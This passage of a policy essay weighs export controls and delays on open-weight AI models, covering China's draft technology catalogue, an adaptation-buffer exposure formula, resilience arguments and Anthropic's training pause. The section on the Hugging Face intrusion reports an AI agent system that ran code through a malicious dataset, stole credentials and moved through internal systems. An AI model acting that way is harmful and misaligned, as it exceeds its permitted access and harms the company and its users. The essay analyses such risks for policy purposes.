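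The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reports that a Reuters source expected a final version before 2027, with guidance to follow. The draft's registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue is in force. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It must state the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. Transfers already under way must also be registered.

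An annex sets the thresholds. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, explains that a large model falls under the restrictions if it meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all pass the mark of 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, does not, but Rong counts it among the top ten. The ranking makes the draft harder to avoid than a limit on computing power alone, which developers can stay under by training more efficiently. But the draft's reach depends on which ranking is used, because open-weight models do much better on public benchmarks than on private ones. The draft also bans exports of any model trained on what the government classes as core data and restricts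 exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

The thresholds for agents are more specific. One test covers agents that can break a job into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90 percent of them. Another covers systems that coordinate 60 or more agents working at once. An agent above the general threshold moves from the restricted list to the banned one if a company builds it mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

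Foreigners can still use restricted models through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the ministry does not count this as exporting the technology. Putting a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers does count as an export. By contrast, the American order of June cut off a hosted service and had no effect on weights that anyone could download. China's approach keeps foreign customers connected to Chinese companies, which can monitor them, cut them off and charge them.

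Open-weight releases get the gentlest treatment. The draft leaves out technology that is already public. For new releases, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesperson who promised automatic licences, so that a company can release almost as soon as it reports. Oddly, this means a developer needs a licence that officials may refuse to install a restricted model privately at one foreign bank, but gets one automatically if it offers the same weights to the entire world. The American Diffusion rule similarly controlled closed weights but not open ones.

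This would make no sense if the main purpose were to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Part of the draft does have that purpose, such as the ban on exporting technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, which the spokesperson feared "non-state actors" might use against infrastructure. But much of it concerns ownership. 荣 traces it partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus had ended the deal by August. The catalogue would let the government stop similar sales before they happened.

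The first test of registration went smoothly, according to state-affiliated media. On 22 October, six days after the rule began, 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) adds that neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters. The CCTV-affiliated account had a strong reason to reassure foreign customers. Even if its post is accurate, two approvals in a week show only how officials treat models they are happy to see released, and nobody yet knows how they would treat one that worried them.

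### Whether China will always release

Opponents of American limits on open-weight models often assume that Chinese companies will publish theirs regardless, which looked much less certain in July than it does now. Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West's access* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that China's commerce ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether and how they could stop foreign users from downloading weights. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes options that went as far as barring public release. By October the ministry was offering automatic licences instead. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told a CCTV-affiliated account that the published draft reflected many of the companies' objections.

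So the Chinese government considered restricting open releases and decided against it. Webster gives several reasons why this suits the government. Open releases win China goodwill, bring business to its cloud companies, help developers who lack the chips to serve all their users, and undercut the high prices of American laboratories. He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change the government's position, because it already watches the Chinese internet closely. But he thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change it.

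The draft gives officials the means to act if they change their minds. They could replace automatic licences with case-by-case review without writing a new law. They could also use a broad reading of the ban on malicious-code technology as grounds to stop a particular release, since frontier models that find software flaws can usually write the attacks too. Through registration, the government learns of a listed export while it can still prevent it.

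The premise that China will always release model weights is therefore a forecast about Chinese policy, and at present a fairly good one. An American official deciding whether to restrict open-weight models next year can sensibly assume that strong Chinese models will remain available. That assumption would be a mistake for models that could seriously help someone attack Chinese power stations or make a virus, because the Chinese government would have the same reason as the American government to hold them back.

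Holding such models back would not require an agreement with the United States. It would prove wrong the prediction that everyone will soon have them, but it would not address Amodei's fear of an authoritarian state with the strongest models.

The ministry does not expect to restrict any given technology permanently. Its spokesperson promised in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) to remove items from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Like Sullivan in 2022, Chinese officials are trying to keep a lead for a while, and they think doing so is worth the administrative work.

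## Is a delay worth its cost?

Premise 4 of the inevitability argument is that a restriction that only delays a technology is not worth its cost. The US and Chinese governments evidently disagree, since both restrict exports to keep a lead for a few years. But a lead over a rival state does not protect against a terrorist or criminal gang that will eventually get the same model. A delay helps against them mainly if other people use the extra months to prepare.

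### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this preparation time an adaptation buffer, the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to almost anyone who wants it. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely. She thinks that would fail because reaching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually the traces in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

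She does support short delays. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back the weights of their strongest models. Forecasters can lengthen it by spotting a dangerous capability before it arrives, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Forecasting has the advantage of not restricting anyone's access.

Most of her examples of how to use the time are ordinary public works. Governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, plan for recovery after a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment, and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had argued similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones, so societies should also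 learn to limit the harm from capabilities that do spread.

### Months of exposure

As before, L is the time a capability takes to spread and d is the time a restriction adds, both now in months. Suppose defenders start work when the capability first appears and finish after D months. The exposure, meaning the time when anyone can use the capability and the defence is not ready, is

E = max(0, D − L − d)

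Based on its tests, the British government puts the lag for hacking at four to seven months. The table sets the lag, L, at seven months and shows what a six-month restriction would achieve.

| Months to build the defence | Exposure without the restriction | Exposure with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 24 | 17 | 11 |
| 48 | 41 | 35 |

A company that can fix its web browser and update every copy within three months gains nothing from the restriction. A hospital group that needs two years to replace its old computers gains six months of safety. If each month of exposure does harm h, the value of the delay is

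v(d) = h × min(d, max(0, D − L))

If the restriction costs $12 billion, it is worth it for the hospitals if h is above $2 billion a month. For a defence that takes 12 months, only five of the six extra months count, so h has to exceed $2.4 billion a month. For the browser, no value of h is high enough. Premise 4 is therefore true of only some threats, so an argument that covers all restrictions at once cannot be right.

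Real defences arrive gradually, so a delay prevents less harm than the table implies, though it removes a larger share of the total. If protection rises steadily from nothing to complete over 24 months, about 70 percent of targets are still unprotected when the capability spreads in month 7, and the harm from then on equals about 6.0 months of full exposure. A six-month restriction reduces that to about 2.5 months. The delay therefore saves 3.5 months of full exposure instead of six, and if it costs $12 billion, h would have to exceed about $3.4 billion a month for it to be worthwhile. The harm falls by 58 percent, compared with a 35 percent fall in exposure in the table.

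The formula also assumes that defenders start work on the first day. If they wait until attacks begin, the exposure lasts D months however long the restriction was, and the delay only postpones the harm. Premise 4 could turn out to be right in practice this way. Toner also raises the risk that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer for that capability would be close to zero, and no restriction on new models could lengthen it.

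### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and developed it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), both from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

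Opponents of restricting model weights argue that restrictions cannot work for long. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, a wealthy state can easily afford the training, and criminals will ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, a government has to watch more people to keep the restriction working.

They also think restriction makes a society fragile. If officials rely on keeping a capability secret, one leak or cheaper training method exposes everybody at once, and the damage is greater because nobody built other defences. Restriction also leaves the market to a few companies. When many products depend on the same model, one flaw affects them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. Only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. David Sacks, the White House adviser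 on AI, made a political version of this point in July. He wrote that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly" by revenue and wanted the government to remove their open competitors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Resilience, by contrast, works against any attacker. A power company that fixes security flaws in its computer network is safer whether hackers work by hand or use a closed or open model. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws faster than any person could, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a tool for defenders, who paid for much of their development and had better access to the software under test.

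The two concede that the early internet went through a bad period in which 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and small government agencies at real risk. They write that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time. They call Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of a strong model to secure their own software, important but insufficient. Their position is fairly close to Toner's.

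The remaining dispute is over how much time a restriction can gain. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that it is a few months at most, because open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. But that figure is L, the lag that exists while Chinese companies are free to publish, not d, the time a further restriction would add. An American restriction alone would add almost nothing, but if the Chinese government also held back the same class of model, most of the world might wait years for it.

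In the formula, shortening D by six months does as much good as adding six months to the lag. It also restricts nobody's access, and a repaired network is still better protected when the next model arrives. These are strong reasons to prefer resilience wherever the government can deliver it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain that it often doesn't, because resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, companies and local bodies, whereas a restriction may need only an order from the executive branch. An official who doesn't expect the money has a better case for a delay, but also less reason to think anyone will use the extra time.

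They also object to calculations like the one above because, they argue, nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so expected costs and benefits are guesses. They conclude that governments should prefer measures that help whichever guess is right. The objection applies fully to h, for which no credible figure exists. It applies much less to L and D, because evaluators measure the lag and engineers can estimate how long a repair will take. Those two numbers are enough to identify the threats for which a delay would be useless.

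### Marginal risk

The US government used a different test in NTIA's July 2024 report to President Biden on open-weight models. NTIA assessed marginal risk, the extra danger from publishing weights compared with what people could already do using closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for the future, and recommended monitoring.

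Restricting the strongest models would not stop people from making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. NTIA's chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that people were making these images with models far smaller than any the government was considering restricting. It also reports that, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, no study had yet measured how much a model trained on virology papers would help someone make a biological weapon.

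The test usefully stops people from blaming open models for what a search engine can do. Its weakness is that each published model becomes one of the existing tools against which officials judge the next. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5 percent, every one of them looks minor, but together they raise it by 63 percent.

Marginal risk also depends on how soon others would publish a comparable model. If a second developer is sure to publish an equally capable model in two months, the first adds at most two months of exposure by publishing now. This favours openness for models that others have nearly matched, and waiting when only one or two laboratories have a capability.

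### The Hugging Face intrusion

Defenders sometimes need open models. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, and the incident later helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines, and the agents then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events.

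The security team first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the team did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

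Fortune (2026) reported that the blocked models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that the intruder was a combination of OpenAI models, including one not yet released. Sherman (2026) noted in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that American models had attacked an American company and a Chinese model had helped it recover. Sacks concluded that there was no point in limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely.

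The intrusion is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that no outside company can switch off. It also shows that keeping weights private does not make a model harmless, since at least one of the attacking models was still under its developer's control. The intrusion is weaker evidence against delaying releases. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier in hacking and was good enough for this job. If a restriction had delayed its release by six months, the team would have had to use an older open model, and nobody has tested how well one would have done.

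Providers could also solve much of the problem by giving verified security teams versions of their models without the filters. That would not help a small company that had never applied, or one whose logs were too sensitive to send anywhere. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model before they need it, and says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

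### Biology

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei feared that attackers would be quicker than defenders in biology. He argued that an attacker with a capable model might need only "widely available materials", while a defence would take several years even in the best case. His example of such a defence was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

If he is right, D in biology is several years and a delay of a few months barely matters. In the table, a further six months of delay still leaves 35 months of exposure to a threat that takes 48 months to counter. A short restriction would therefore be pointless. To be useful, a restriction would have to keep a model with this ability private until the defences existed, however long that took.

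Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger is smaller, because an attacker must still obtain materials and equipment and have the practical skill to use them, and governments can act on each of those steps now. So they disagree with Amodei largely over whether an attacker could use "widely available materials". If making a dangerous virus requires made-to-order DNA, companies can screen the orders, and screening can be set up much faster than a vaccine can be developed. If it doesn't, screening will miss the attacker. Biologists could settle much of this by experiment, though some of the experiments would be dangerous.

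The pre-release tests Amodei supports could answer such questions for each model. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which developers would release a model's weights only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be mitigated. Either rule ties the length of the delay to the state of the defences instead of a date. Both fail if one capable developer ignores them, but Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because an attack would harm China too.

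### Slowing one developer

Anthropic also put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though his group thinks this is slightly too low.

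Two or three days is about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. The loss is so large because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so it could still develop better methods.

A waiting period slows the research itself. Amodei has proposed that after training a much stronger model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Lifland's group estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one model, so their agreement is not independent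 confirmation. Both are also far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

None of these figures measures a delay in spread. A pause at the frontier changes when a capability first appears, while a restriction on weights changes when everyone else gets it. The buffer is the time between those two dates. If a pause delays both by three days, exposure stays the same unless defenders have already started work based on a forecast. If one company pauses and open-weight developers do not, the buffer may shrink.

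Anthropic's pause can still protect the buffer by helping to prevent theft of the weights. Amodei said its main purposes were better alignment and better security for the weights. If a model were stolen the day it was finished, the thief would have it with no lag, so six weeks spent preventing a theft could be worth more than the two or three days suggest. The alignment work has a separate value, because Toner leaves the danger of losing control of AI out of her argument. Although people have long experience of adapting to criminals with new tools, they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

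A pause by one company could also gain more time if others copied it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that limits the company's losses by letting it resume training if nobody follows. He admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers accept that people cannot prevent superintelligence but want to put it off until 2040 so that the world is ready. They therefore reject premise 4 completely.

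### What enforcement costs

A restriction becomes more intrusive to enforce the longer it lasts. Training a model to a given capability takes fewer chips every year, so inspectors who could begin by visiting a few dozen large data centres would eventually have to search ordinary office buildings. The benefit of the restriction, however, stops growing once the defences are ready. A delay of months aimed at a particular threat can therefore be worthwhile even where a permanent ban on the same model would do far more harm than good.

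Some proposals would reduce the drawbacks of a delay by building the checks into the chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, supports chips that record large training runs and periodically confirm that their owners follow the rules. He concedes that a government could use the same machinery to watch legitimate researchers, hurt a favoured company's competitors or cut off its own opponents. His safeguards include tamper-evident logs, rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and a requirement that several parties approve any shutdown. Some nuclear weapons similarly need more than one authorised person to arm them. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but a country that fears others might jointly switch off its chips would still look for chips without the feature.

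Narayanan and Kapoor also object more generally that restrictions limit freedom. A restriction on what companies may publish falls on people who have done no harm, rests on a prediction, and often comes by executive order without a vote. They fear it would become permanent, since other powerful digital technologies will follow AI. The history they recount is mixed on whether restrictions last. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would at first have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online, but Congress eventually passed a version limited to people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also gave up its controls on encryption. But the federal surveillance that grew after terrorists began using dynamite never went away. An expiry date in the law would help, and so would meeting their demand that supporters of restrictions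 state in advance where they would stop.

A delay would harm poorer countries, which would have had no say in the decision. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 percent. Most other countries cannot train a strong model, but they can download one, adapt it to their own language and run it without sending their citizens' records abroad. Without open weights, they would depend on foreign companies or on unofficial copies that nobody supervises.

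Gomes's evidence for that last effect is weak. He relies partly on chip smuggling and partly on a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools, and neither shows what people do when a government withholds weights. His point about dependence is stronger, but it applies mainly to broad and lasting restrictions. A clinic in a country with few chips could not run a model the size of Kimi K3 on its own machines anyway. It needs small models, which a restriction on the most dangerous ones could exempt. But if those small models were distilled from the large ones, a six-month delay in releasing the large models would also delay the clinic's.
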